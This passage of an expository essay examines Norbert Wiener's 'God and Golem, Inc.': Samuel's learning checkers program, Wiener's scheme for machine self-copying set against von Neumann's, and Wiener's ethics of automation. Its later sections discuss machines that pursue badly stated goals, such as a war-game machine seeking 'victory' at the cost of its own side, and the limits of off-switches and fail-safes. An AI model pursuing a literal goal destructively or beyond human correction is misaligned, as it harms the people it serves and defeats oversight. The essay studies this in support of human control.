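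In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener answers the objection without mentioning Samuel's reply. He grants that in one sense the designer built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but says it doesn't follow that the designer foresaw all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating the machine, and he did have trouble. Wiener adds that Samuel, who by his own account was no checkers expert, could win again after some more instruction and practice. Burck wrote in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him." Wiener and Burck may both be right about different dates, since Samuel and the program were both improving. Wiener's argument requires only one period in which the machine was ahead.

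Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from. He chose the goal, the list of features and the rule for changing weights, and the program had no purposes of its own. Wiener's argument did not depend on its having any, and the two men disagreed less about whether machines had wills than Samuel's reply suggests. Reviewing an earlier article of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quoted a 1952 passage in which Wiener says that the dangers of the machine are not those of "an independent will and purpose." Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid.

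Wiener was right that knowing the rules does not mean knowing the results, and Samuel's own paper provides the best evidence. The generalizing program never learned to play conventional openings but soon played a good middle game, a style Samuel didn't design. He also discovered some of the program's useful features more or less by accident, including one unrelated to ordinary checkers lore.

But Wiener's proof falls short of his conclusion, because Samuel's defeats alone don't show that the machine had formed new habits. A programmer can understand everything about a program that never learns and still lose to it, because he can't calculate as fast. Samuel's own explanation, speed and memory, would account for the defeats. Speed was, however, part of Wiener's case in 1960, because he feared that understanding would come too late.

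Samuel couldn't predict what his program would learn, but it was also wrong to say he had lost control of it. He could stop it or return it to an earlier state by hand, and he did so when the learning went wrong. The unpredictability is harmless in checkers, because nothing happens between moves that he can't undo. Wiener worried about machines whose actions would take effect before anyone had time to examine them, and Samuel's insistence that every intention originates with a programmer doesn't address that case.

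Neither man persuaded the other. Samuel wrote his 1981 comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, and said in the covering letter that it had been hard to disagree so much and still write a satisfactory review. He described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. He also admitted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected in the early 1950s.

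### Checkers and chess after 1963

Wiener thought that with more study of the endgame the checkers program "may begin to approach master level." He was too optimistic. In 1962 the program had won a widely publicised game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM presented as one of the country's best. Schaeffer shows that Nealey had not yet won even his state championship, and that both sides blundered. In the rematch, Nealey posted his moves to IBM on cards, won one game and drew the other five. Wiener had used correspondence chess as his example of how a player gets to know an opponent, human or mechanical, through moves alone. Nealey came to think that the machine's "complete lack of imagination" was its most formidable strength.

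In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but acknowledged that the program still could not outplay masters. Publicity nonetheless left some people with the impression that he had solved checkers. Schaeffer recalls that in 1992 he asked a Canadian funding official why the agency had rejected his checkers project, and the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer's team solved it in 2007, finding that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. None of this affects Wiener's argument about makers and creatures, which requires only that the program beat Samuel.

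The forecast for chess has held up better, though it was not really Wiener's. In 1960 he said that friends working on the problem expected a machine to play master chess in ten to twenty-five years, but that he was no chess expert and would not make a prediction himself. In the book he gives the forecast as the general opinion of his friends who play chess reasonably well, and leaves out the disclaimer. He also said in 1960 that existing machines could play a respectable amateur game, but in the book he calls them "comparatively poor things" that seldom reach that level. Burck reported in 1964 that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, which agrees with the book.

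The forecast would run out in 1985 if counted from the article, or in 1988 if counted from the preface. Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating from the United States Chess Federation in 1983, which was 23 years after the article. So Wiener's friends were right, though only near the late end of their range. They did much better than the economist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and, according to Burck, still stood by the prediction in 1964. No machine beat a reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

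Wiener expected chess to take much more thought than checkers because it would need separate strategies for the opening, the middle game and the end. But the chess machine Belle owed its strength mainly to search, using special circuits that examined more than a hundred thousand positions a second. Search, which Wiener left out of his description of Samuel's program, did the most to bring chess machines up to master level.

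His friends also predicted that once machines reached that level, people would lose interest in chess. But millions of people still play, and many train with programs that no human can beat. Wiener also expected Go, the East Asian board game, to keep challenging engineers, and it did until 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

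## Wiener on machines that copy themselves

Samuel's program showed that a machine could beat its maker. Wiener next asked whether a machine could make another machine in its own image. He answered that it could, although he wrote that people naturally assume otherwise because they want to glorify God above man and man above matter. He described one way of doing it as what mathematicians call an existence proof, in which a single case shows that something is possible. He didn't think it was the only way, and he was sure that living things reproduce differently.

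The argument in *God and Golem, Inc.* is a paraphrase for general readers, though Wiener still advised those who disliked difficult passages to skip it. He gave the technical version in a chapter he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). That chapter relies on the mathematics of his *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958).

### Looking alike and working alike

Wiener first has to define the image of a machine. He begins with Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek legend, who carved a statue of his ideal woman, Galatea. The statue was a pictorial image, because it only looked like her. When the gods brought it to life, it became an operative image, Wiener's term for a copy that does what the original does, whether or not the two look alike. His modern example is the printed circuit. A press prints the pattern of an electric circuit in metallic ink, and the print then works as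 a circuit.

An operative image can replace the original in its action, which Wiener calls a much deeper similarity than a likeness in appearance. He can therefore ignore what a machine is made of and consider only how it transforms messages, which can be any series of measurable quantities, such as a changing voltage. Two devices that give the same output for every input are operative images of each other, even if one contains vacuum tubes and the other transistors.

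### Testing a machine with noise

To copy a machine in this sense, an engineer has to find out how it responds to every possible input. Engineers already knew how to do this for linear circuits, in which adding two inputs adds their outputs. If the input is a steady oscillation, the output oscillates at the same frequency, though it may be stronger or weaker and shifted in time. An engineer who has measured those two changes at every frequency can predict the circuit's response to any input.

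The method fails for a nonlinear device, such as one that squares its input. An input of 1 gives 1, but two such inputs added together give 4. An oscillation at one frequency comes out at twice that frequency, with a constant added. Wiener compared his colleagues' attempts to extend the linear methods to such devices with the last stages of Ptolemy's astronomy, when astronomers added correction after correction until the system collapsed.

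Wiener proposed testing the machine with random noise instead. An electric current is a stream of separate electrons that arrive at irregular intervals, so it fluctuates slightly. Engineers call this the shot effect and usually regard it as a nuisance, but several instrument makers sold generators that produced it on purpose. Given enough time, such noise will match any message as closely as desired. The statistics of a machine's response to noise therefore contain its response to every other input, and Wiener calls them an operative image of the machine.

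A machine can therefore produce a message, and the message can produce another machine. Wiener recalls the joke, by either Bernard Shaw or Samuel Butler, that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg. He also returns to his old idea that a human being could conceivably be sent over a telegraph line. He thought this impracticable for people, perhaps for ever, but entirely achievable for simple machines.

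### The black box and the white boxes

Wiener calls the machine to be copied a black box, meaning that nobody knows what is inside it. Beside it he puts a bank of white boxes, machines of known structure built in advance. Each performs one standard operation on the input, and its output is a product of Hermite polynomials in the Laguerre coefficients of the input's past.

A machine's output may depend on all its past input, which no apparatus can store. The white boxes therefore work from a set of weighted averages of that input, called the Laguerre coefficients. One average uses weights that fade from the present backwards. The others use weights that also switch between positive and negative as they fade, which captures finer detail about when inputs arrived. Ordinary resistors, capacitors and coils can compute these averages. The Hermite polynomials then supply the squares, cubes and products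 that no linear circuit can produce. For a single quantity x they are 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on, each divided by a constant.

These operations have three useful properties. Added together in the right amounts, they can approximate the black box. Each one, fed with standard noise, gives an output whose square averages 1. And they are orthogonal, which means that if two different white boxes receive the same noise, the product of their outputs averages zero. Because of this, the copying apparatus can measure how much of each operation the black box contains without interference from the others. It works as follows:

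1. A noise generator feeds the same noise to the black box and to a white box.
2. A multiplier takes the product of the two outputs from moment to moment.
3. An averaging circuit finds the mean of that product over time. This is the white box's coefficient, the amount of its output that the copy needs.
4. The coefficient sets a potentiometer, a device that scales a voltage as a volume knob does, on that white box's output.
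5. When every white box has its setting, the apparatus adds their scaled outputs together, and the sum imitates the black box.

In theory, the average in step 3 should cover every noise the generator could produce. A theorem in mathematical physics shows that averaging over one infinitely long run of noise gives the same result, except in a set of cases with a total probability of zero.

Wiener has each measured coefficient appear directly as a potentiometer setting, so no engineer has to read it from a meter and turn the knob by hand. In *Cybernetics* he adds that, with feedback, all the white boxes can find their settings at the same time. The black box has then passed its pattern of action "by its own operation" to a bank of white boxes that could have taken on any pattern.

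### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple for a black box without memory, because its output depends only on the present input x and the Laguerre coefficients aren't needed. Suppose x is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then x² averages 1, x³ averages 0 and x⁴ averages 3. Suppose also that the black box computes 3 + 2x + x², although the experimenter doesn't know this.

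| White box | Product with the black box's output | Average, which is the coefficient | Scaled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2x + x² | 3 + 0 + 1 = **4** | 4 |
| x | 3x + 2x² + x³ | 0 + 2 + 0 = **2** | 2x |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | (x⁴ + 2x³ + 2x² − 2x − 3)/√2 | (3 + 0 + 2 − 0 − 3)/√2 = **√2** | x² − 1 |

The scaled outputs add up to 4 + 2x + x² − 1, or 3 + 2x + x², which is what the black box computes. If the last white box had computed plain x² instead, the copy would have computed 4 + 2x + 6x². The error arises because 1 and x² aren't orthogonal, so the measurement counts the same part of the output twice.

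The result is exact only because the bank contains every operation the black box uses. Without the last white box, the copy would compute 4 + 2x. Wiener's method guarantees that this is the best copy the two remaining boxes can make, measured by average squared error under noise. This copy would be fairly close for ordinary inputs, giving 4 instead of 3 when x is 0. For an input of 5, which the noise almost never reaches, it would give 14 instead of 38.

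A black box with a memory needs a much larger bank of white boxes. If they use ten weighted averages of the past and go no higher than cubes, there are already 286 of them. Wiener conceded that multipliers cost more than he would like for a scheme that needs so many, but he said this was a separate question from whether the scheme was possible. He hoped for a cheaper multiplier from the laboratory of Dennis Gabor, an engineer at Imperial College in London who had his own method of copying machines. When Wiener wrote the preface to the new *Cybernetics*, he was still waiting for Gabor to tell him how accurate the multiplier was.

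### What the method leaves out

Wiener overstates what the method can do in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he writes that the white boxes can approximate any machine whatever, although he requires the black box to be stable. In *Cybernetics* he says only that they cover a very general class. A lamp with a push-button switch lies outside that class. Whether a press turns the lamp on depends on how many presses came before, however long ago, but the white boxes' averages give the distant past almost no weight.

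The larger difficulty is that somebody has to build the white boxes, the noise generator, the multipliers and the averaging circuits before any copying can start. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-twentieth century, makes this objection and finds the example not entirely satisfactory, because the extra circuitry does the copying and the behaviour being copied plays no active part in its own reproduction. The black box is like a page in a photocopier, which determines what appears on the copy but does none of the copying.

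Wiener's partial defence is that no living thing copies itself unaided either, since a gene needs a suitable medium and a virus uses its host's tissues. He asks whether making a white box into a likeness of a black one is "philosophically very different" from what a gene does. But a virus brings the instructions that direct its host's machinery to make viruses, while the black box only responds to noise as it always does. Wiener showed that one machine's behaviour can pass to another without human help, though calling this self-reproduction stretches the word.

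The copy also takes only its function from the original. If the black box is a tangle of vacuum tubes, the copy is still an orderly bank of white boxes. Wiener admits this but replies that it applies only to the first copying. When one white-box machine is the model for another, the replica has the same structure and behaviour. That is true, but the blank machine had that structure before the copying began, so the parent passes on only its settings.

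### Copying errors and evolution

Wiener wanted his machines to have a heredity on which natural selection could act. Natural selection, in Darwin's theory, requires offspring that resemble their parents, differences that offspring can inherit, and differences in how well those variants survive. Wiener thought of evolution as a kind of learning by the race, comparable to the learning of one machine or animal within its lifetime.

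Inaccurate copying provides the variation. In the worked example, an average over 10,000 independent readings would typically miss the true coefficient of 4 by about 0.02. The new machine keeps that slightly wrong setting, and its own copies inherit the error and add new ones. After a hundred generations the setting would typically have drifted by roughly 0.2.

Wiener accounts for heredity and variation but says nothing about why one variant would leave more copies than another. In his scheme the outside apparatus would copy a useless machine as readily as a good one. To get selection, somebody would have to choose which machines to copy, or make the copying depend on how well a machine performs.

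The scheme also allows machines to inherit acquired characteristics, which Wiener calls "very doubtful" in living things. The apparatus measures what a machine does when it is copied, so a fault that the machine developed last week also passes to its copies.

### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented the idea to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that the two processes were entirely different and any analogy between them superficial. They said that machines are made of iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure has nothing to do with how the machines work, whereas living matter is living down to its molecules. They added that biologists already understood how living matter multiplies. The two strands of the double spiral separate, and each gathers the molecular pieces needed to rebuild the other.

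Wiener accepted that the details differ. But he pointed out that fine structure matters in newer machines that depend on solid-state physics, and that living things probably aren't alive below the level of the molecule. He thought it presumptuous to deny that one kind of system could help us understand the other. He argued that people who reject an analogy without proof take as great a risk as people who assert one without evidence, though they seem more cautious. This is a fair defence of considering the analogy, but it doesn't show that his analogy is good.

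He also argued that the template account was incomplete because the gene must somehow communicate with the loose pieces around it, and he supposed that some kind of radiation carried the message. In *Cybernetics* he suggested that the frequencies of molecular spectra might carry the identity of biological substances. But the biochemists were right. Matching bases attract each other through weak chemical bonds at very close range, and enzymes join the pieces into a new strand. Wiener's description of a gene as a combination of amino acids and nucleic acids was also out of date, since by 1963 there was strong evidence that genes consist of nucleic acid alone.

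The biochemists could have made a stronger objection than the one about iron and brass. A cell copies its DNA sequence whatever that sequence does, so a change with no effect on the organism still passes to its offspring. Wiener's apparatus copies what a machine does, whatever its structure, and can't detect a difference that has no effect on the output. This weakens his comparison between the white box and the medium around a gene.

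### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) took on the harder problem of a machine that builds a copy of its own body. Arthur Burks edited the book after von Neumann's death, reconstructing part of it from a poor transcript of lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Scholem also named von Neumann in his 1965 address.

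Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. In lectures in 1948, he had described eight kinds of part, including rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine catches parts that drift against it, identifies them, and puts them together.

It might seem natural for such a machine to examine itself and build a match. Von Neumann thought this would be very difficult, because a machine's parts connect in every direction and it is hard even to keep track of which ones have already been recorded. He used a coded description instead, a chain of girders that works like a punched tape. The design has three main units:

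- The constructor takes a description of any machine, uses it up, and builds that machine.
- The copier takes a description, uses it up, and produces two identical ones.
- The control unit runs the copier and then the constructor, attaches the remaining description to the new machine, and cuts the pair loose.

If the description covers the constructor, copier and control unit together, the result is another such machine with its own description. The parent has then given away its only description and can't reproduce again, but Burks notes that it can if the copier makes three copies. Von Neumann argued that the design isn't circular, because he had defined each unit to work for any machine before applying it to this one.

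The machine uses the description on its tape in two ways, one of which is simply to copy it, as Pesavento explains in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that this is not the simplest way for a machine to replicate, but von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve. He added a unit to do other work and showed that a random change in the part of the description that covers this unit appears in every later generation, while a change in the part that covers the copying machinery usually leaves the offspring sterile. He required heritable changes partly to exclude crystals, which make more of themselves but which nobody wants to call self-reproducing.

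The potentiometer settings in Wiener's scheme correspond to von Neumann's description, and the noise apparatus copies them from one bank of white boxes to another. Nothing in the scheme corresponds to the constructor, which would have to build the bank. Von Neumann's machines can also build machines more complicated than themselves, because a description can be of any length, whereas a white-box machine can change its settings but not add boxes. Von Neumann guessed that a machine needs some minimum number of parts, perhaps in the millions, to make something more complicated than itself, and that machines below that minimum can make only things simpler than themselves.

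Wiener says in *Cybernetics* that von Neumann had already answered the question of whether a machine can be complicated enough to reproduce itself, and he presents his own contribution as an actual procedure for doing it. This was a reasonable claim, since Wiener's machine needed only components that engineers could buy or build, while von Neumann's existed only on paper and his design left out fuel and energy. Von Neumann's later version, a pattern on a grid of squares, needed about 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape. The first computer implementation, a simplified one, appeared in 1995.

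By the time Wiener wrote, however, the geneticist Lionel Penrose had built self-reproducing objects out of wood. *From Idea to Reality* describes his simplest set, which had two kinds of block, A and B, that could hook together as A-B or B-A. When Penrose shook a channel full of loose blocks, none linked. When he first put in a linked A-B pair, loose blocks that bumped into it joined as more A-B pairs, and a B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. Here the original takes part in the copying and passes its structure to the copies, although much of the process depends on the carefully shaped blocks. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby observed that even a yawn reproduces itself in a room full of people. Wiener's black box is more like the yawn than von Neumann's machine, since almost everything that makes the copy lies outside it.

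### From God to man to machine

Wiener started from the creation of man in Genesis. When human beings have children, he wrote, man makes man in his own image, which seems to be either an echo of God's act or the prototype for it. He suggested that divine creation, the begetting of living things and the reproduction of machines all belong to "the same order of phenomena". He expected the idea to disturb people as Darwin had, and thought that being compared to a machine would offend human pride more than being compared to an ape. But he warned readers not to take his machine too seriously as a model of biological reproduction, and still less as a complete model of divine creation.

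Wiener's proof covers only the step from one machine to another. The golem legend is about a human being who makes something in the human image, and Wiener's evidence for that step is the learning machine, which does something people do. The golem doesn't appear in his chapters on copying, but the oldest golem story fits his distinction between pictorial and operative images well. When Rabbi Zera spoke to the man Rava had made, he was testing him much as an engineer tests a black box, and the man's silence showed that he was only a pictorial image.

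The publisher's description of Wiener's book includes the question of whether God is to golem as man is to machines. The analogy works only if the golem is Adam, and "an embryo Adam" is indeed how the golem is described there, in agreement with the Talmudic legend about Adam's first hours. In the Prague legend, though, a rabbi makes the golem, so the golem corresponds to the machine and the rabbi to the engineer.

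Wiener's definition raises a problem for the religious half of the analogy. If an operative image can replace its original, and man is God's image in that sense, then man could replace God. The golem in the Ben Sira story warns of almost exactly this. Wiener doesn't draw that conclusion, and his analogy requires only that man resemble God in the power to make things in his own image. Machines, however, were already replacing people, because automation was putting workers out of jobs.

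## Wiener on obedient machines and the responsibility of their users

The last of Wiener's three topics is the coordination of machine and man, which he treats as a matter of ethics. He names the golem only twice in the body of *God and Golem, Inc.*, at the start of this discussion and on the final page, and neither passage concerns a servant's obedience.

### The two golem passages

Wiener opens the fifth chapter by imagining a scholar two hundred years earlier who claims to make machines that learn games or reproduce themselves. The Inquisition would have dressed him in the sanbenito, the gown its victims wore, and handed him over for execution. He could escape only by convincing a great patron that he could turn base metals into gold, as Rabbi Loew had convinced the Emperor Rudolf. Wiener mentions the golem in passing, adding that Loew "claimed that his incantations blew breath of life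 into the Golem of clay."

As that sentence is written, Loew persuaded the emperor with a promise of gold, and the golem was a separate claim. The usual Prague legend does not mention gold. Loew did have an audience with Rudolf in 1592, and Rudolf's court was famous for its alchemists, so Wiener may have combined the two. Or he may have meant, more loosely, that the golem won Loew the emperor's protection. The joke works either way. Wiener says that even now, an inventor who proved his magic useful to a computing-machine company could cast black spells "from now till doomsday" without personal risk.

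In *Cybernetics* Wiener had accused the rabbi of blasphemy. Here he mocks the patrons who will forgive any magic that pays.

The other passage is on page 95, the last of the book. Wiener there calls the machine the golem's modern counterpart and claims to have said so already, though he had not done so explicitly, and the comparison on page 49 comes closest. He justifies his title by saying that he has discussed the creative activity of God, man and machine under one heading, and he thinks the title is within an author's normal liberty. So the golem stands for something that a human being has made. Wiener doesn't explain the "Inc.", though the company that buys the inventor's magic would be a good reason for it.

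### Sorcery and simony

Wiener next asks what sorcery is and why people condemned it as a sin. He takes his answer from the Black Mass, a perverted form of the Catholic Mass. He argues that the sorcerer who takes part believes nearly everything an orthodox Catholic believes. Both think that an ordained priest turns the Host, the consecrated bread, into the body of Christ, that the Host can then work further miracles, and that a priest keeps his power even after the Church has expelled him. Someone who accepts all this and is willing to be damned may well think of using the Host for his own advantage. For Wiener the magic is good, and the sorcerer sins by diverting it from the glory of God.

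Simony is the related sin of buying and selling church offices and the powers that go with them. It is named after Simon Magus, who in the New Testament offers the apostle Peter money for the Christians' miraculous powers. Wiener imagines how hurt Simon must have been when Peter refused such an honourable bargain, and says that captains of industry react the same way when inventors decline their flattering offers. He writes that simony is of course extinct in a rational age, but he repeats the claim and ends the sentence with a question mark.

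Wiener thinks that using automation for personal profit or to let loose nuclear war is wrong whether or not God exists. He calls this use of "great powers for base purposes" the full moral equivalent of sorcery and simony. He doesn't condemn making the machines. He considers studying how to build automata legitimate curiosity, and only some of the motives for automation sinful.

One weakness of the comparison is that machines have no agreed purpose, whereas the sorcerer and the believer in the Black Mass agree on what the Host is for, so both can recognise its misuse. Wiener also offers no test for telling which profits are base. Read literally, his definition would condemn anyone who automates a workshop to earn a living. His earlier writing suggests that he meant something narrower. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he complained that industrialists take all the profit out of an industry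 and let the public pick up the pieces. He also called the automatic machine the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, since anyone who competes with it must accept the conditions of slaves.

### The gadget worshiper

Wiener finds the sinful motives in a type of engineer, or organiser of engineers, whom he calls the gadget worshiper. This person admires machines because they obey and relieve him of responsibility. Wiener knew the type best from American business but thought that communist countries had it too. The gadget worshiper is impatient with human beings because they are undependable, and this shows in the subordinates he chooses, who are meek and industrious but usually ineffective once they have to act without him. When he learns that machines can do some of their work, he is delighted to have a servant that is fast, reliable and "never talking back."

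Wiener compares this servant with the Slave of the Lamp, who needs no day off, television set or servants' quarters, and appears from nowhere when someone rubs the lamp. The slave doesn't even give his master a questioning look when the master's plans are morally doubtful. Wiener also mentions the robots of *R.U.R.*, which fit the description only until they revolt. He doesn't use the golem as an example here, though it would have been an excellent one because it cannot speak.

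In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had earlier described a milder version of this man, a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. The engineer was not particularly interested in the music but was very interested in the mechanism. Wiener thought this was admirable in a schoolboy but worrying in someone on whom the country's future depended. Americans had plenty of "know-how," he wrote, but very little "know-what," the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

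The engineer with the piano merely neglects purposes. The gadget worshiper also wants to escape blame for a dangerous or disastrous decision. Wiener admits that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case, but he is sure that it matters a great deal. He says that people shift responsibility onto chance, onto superiors whose policies they cannot question, or onto a device that they don't fully understand but presume to be objective. His examples cover all of these:

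- Shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first.
- Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and whom Israel hanged in 1962, argued in his defence that he had obeyed orders.
- The organisers of a firing squad load some of the rifles with blanks, so that each man can believe he did not kill the prisoner.
- The official who pushes the button in the next atomic war, "whatever side he represents," will soothe his conscience in the same way.

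Wiener also cites an old trick from tales of magic, in which a traveller vows to sacrifice the first living creature he sees when he gets home safely. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah makes such a vow and his daughter comes out to meet him.

These cases differ more than Wiener acknowledges. Castaways who draw lots may be choosing the fairest method they have, and everyone knows that the result is arbitrary. Eichmann could point to people who had in fact given the orders. Only the last of the four examples could involve a machine, and Wiener is predicting it. His phrase "presumed objectivity" is more convincing. A machine is a more tempting excuse than chance because an official can claim that the machine's decision was better than his own, which nobody would claim about drawing straws.

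Wiener had made the moral point more bluntly in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he wrote that a man who throws his responsibility on the machine casts it to the winds and will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind." He extended this to "machines of flesh and blood," meaning government bureaus, armies, corporations and large laboratories that use people as cogs, a description that also fits Eichmann's office.

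### The £200 wish

Wiener then says that sorcery, in both legend and literature, is a personal danger in this life as well as a road to hell. He retells three tales, and he thinks one of them, W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw," carries this principle to its logical conclusion.

In Wiener's summary, after the son of an English working family has left for his factory job, his parents entertain a sergeant-major back from India. Their guest shows them a dried monkey's paw that an Indian holy man has enchanted to prove the folly of defying fate. It grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death, and the sergeant-major, who was the second, finds his own experiences too terrible to describe. He is about to throw the paw on the fire when the father rescues it and wishes for £200.

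Soon a man from the factory tells the parents that their son has died in an accident. The company admits no responsibility but offers its sympathy and £200. At the mother's suggestion, they wish for their son back. One night they hear knocking and somehow know that it is their son's ghost. They use the third wish to send it away.

The father asked for £200 and set no other condition, so any way of getting the money satisfied the wish, including his son's death. Wiener says that unless you add that you don't want the money at the cost of your son's life, you will get it whether he lives or dies. The second wish fails in the same way, because the parents ask for their son's return without saying that he should be alive. The third wish only undoes the second. Wiener calls magic of this kind "singularly literal-minded," because it delivers exactly what people ask for, even if they meant or needed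 something else.

Adding the missing condition would have saved the son but wouldn't have made the wish safe. The £200 could still have come as compensation for an injury to the father, or for a fire that destroyed the house. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, so better wording reduces the danger without removing it. Wiener's later remarks on foresight suggest that he knew this.

Wiener (1949) had already warned, fifteen years before *God and Golem, Inc.*, that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask. He wrote this in *The Machine Age*, an essay for *The New York Times*, which did not print it at the time. According to John Markoff, who published excerpts there in 2013, the Sunday editor requested a rewrite. When the paper later asked for the first draft again so that it could combine the two versions, Wiener was in Mexico and gave up on the essay.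 The excerpts include the stories of the monkey's paw and the genie but don't mention the golem.

Wiener changed his mind about which machines the monkey's paw resembled. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he used it for machines that cannot learn, and the angry djinnee for machines that can. In 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. The two views are compatible, because a learning machine can pursue exactly the goal it has by means nobody foresaw. Samuel's checkers program arrived at weights that nobody had chosen, yet it would have learned to lose its pieces if he had reversed the sign of one fixed number.

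### Victory as the programmers define it

Wiener argues that a machine playing a war game for victory will pursue it even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers have included survival in the definition of victory. Suppose, to use an example that is not Wiener's, that the side that destroys more of the other's cities wins. A plan that destroys ninety enemy cities and loses eighty counts as a win, while avoiding war counts as a draw, so the machine chooses the first plan. If the programmers add that their own side may lose no more than five cities, the machine has to reject that plan.

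In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener called such a result a "nominal victory on points." He also gave a peaceful example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsalable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Samuel replied that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, but that doesn't help the owner, who put in the wrong goal himself.

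Wiener suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering letting learning machines choose the moment to launch atomic weapons. His only evidence was that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption. He had better reasons to distrust the definitions of victory that such machines would receive. War games always lag behind real wars, and nobody had any experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The number of dead from hunger, disease and the collapse of cities could only be guessed.

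Wiener adds that some people gain from optimistic conjectures about atomic war. If such a war is self-destruction, the army and navy lose much of their purpose, and the missile companies lose an ideal market, in which customers can use the goods only once. People who predict little damage can also pass as patriots. So when they program the war game, many will "ask for the £200" and forget to mention the son. Unlike the father in Jacobs's story, who was merely careless, the programmers and their employers would have an interest in forgetting.

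### Feedback through people and fail-safe devices

Wiener thinks a badly stated wish is most dangerous when it is carried out indirectly and nobody can judge the result until the end. People usually get what they want by a feedback process that goes through them, so they can turn back in time. The father in the story sees nothing between making the wish and hearing the knock at the door. A machine that contains its own feedback, and that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal, puts its user in the father's position. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices, unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree ahead.

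His 1960 article explains why an off switch may not be enough. Wiener writes that a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Operators who can switch a machine off but don't know when to are in a similar condition. If they cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, Wiener warns, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

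Wiener rejects the hope that automation will spare people from thinking, because the designer of a sealed machine has to foresee all the steps before it starts. Someone who does a job himself can plan a few steps, see how they go, and then plan more. The people Wiener calls gadget worshipers imagine that a machine will think for them as an educated Greek slave might have thought for his Roman master. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that such a slave must often have ended up directing the master, because complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

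Engineers' popular answer to the fear of accidental atomic war was to make devices "failsafe," so that if they broke down, they would do so harmlessly. A pump, for example, should empty itself of water if the alternative is to explode under pressure. Wiener considers this approach legitimate and useful against dangers that people understand, but of very little value against dangers that nobody has recognised. The sorcerer's apprentice could have used a float that stopped the broom when the tub was full, because anyone can foresee an overflow, but the father who wished for £200 would not have thought of any such device. Wiener warns that dangers to the whole human race may be apparent only to people who study society very carefully. He concludes that failsafe techniques may be necessary but cannot be sufficient.

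He also thought that people's limited technical power had protected them from bad goals. Producing more food was safe while hunger was the great threat, and telling people to multiply was safe while infant mortality was high. He recalled a dinner at which doctors, including a Nobel laureate, discussed abolishing death from old age. Wiener found the idea terrifying. If doctors could prolong every life indefinitely, they would have to decide when to stop, and each patient might come to see his doctor as his eventual executioner. The doctors' goal was good and clearly stated, but it was safe only because they could not fully achieve it.

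### The human critic

Wiener's main remedy is to divide the work between people and machines. Machines are fast and accurate, while the brain can handle vague ideas that a computer of 1964 would have had to reject as formless. In his short note *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, Zachary Braiterman, a scholar of modern Jewish thought, sees these mixed systems as Wiener's ideal. Wiener's example is an artificial hand in which electrodes pick up signals from the muscles in the stump and use them to drive motors in the fingers. Pressure gauges in the fingertips could then work vibrators against the skin, giving the wearer a substitute for touch and putting the person back in the feedback loop.

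Translation was a harder case, because nobody could write down rules for a good translation. Wiener considers a test in which one machine translates English into Danish, another translates the Danish back, and a person checks the result against the original. He rightly calls this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that copied the text unchanged would pass without translating anything, so the test, like the wish for £200, can be satisfied literally without giving people what they wanted.

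Wiener therefore wants an expert translator to act as critic and correct the machine as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for the expert to choose from, and later it might need only an occasional refresher course. He thought this was the best anyone could hope for from mechanical translation. He was too pessimistic, since people now routinely use machine translations that no linguist has checked, but he was right that the most promising machines would learn from human examples.

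He applied the same reasoning even more strongly to medicine. A machine may help to pick out the facts that matter for a diagnosis, but it doesn't need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. A "closed, permanent policy" in such a machine would sooner or later cause many deaths. He also wanted people to keep revising the standards, because society changes. In an article for a Moscow philosophy journal, he had argued that Marxism and free enterprise were both trying to fix the ideas of an earlier industrial age for ever, and that the danger lay in this rigidity.

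But the critic has to know what a good result is, and Wiener repeats at the end of this discussion that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts." So his remedy can't be used for the machine he feared most, and he doesn't propose another.

### Two separate duties

Wiener argues that a person who uses a machine has two duties. One is to state the purpose well, including what the machine must not sacrifice. The other is to accept responsibility for the result instead of hiding behind the machine. He moves between them quickly, but a person can fail in either one alone. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" words his wish carelessly but never blames the paw. Eichmann's superiors got what they asked for, and better wording would not have made the deportations less criminal. Eichmann's defence was wrong because he treated obedience as an excuse.

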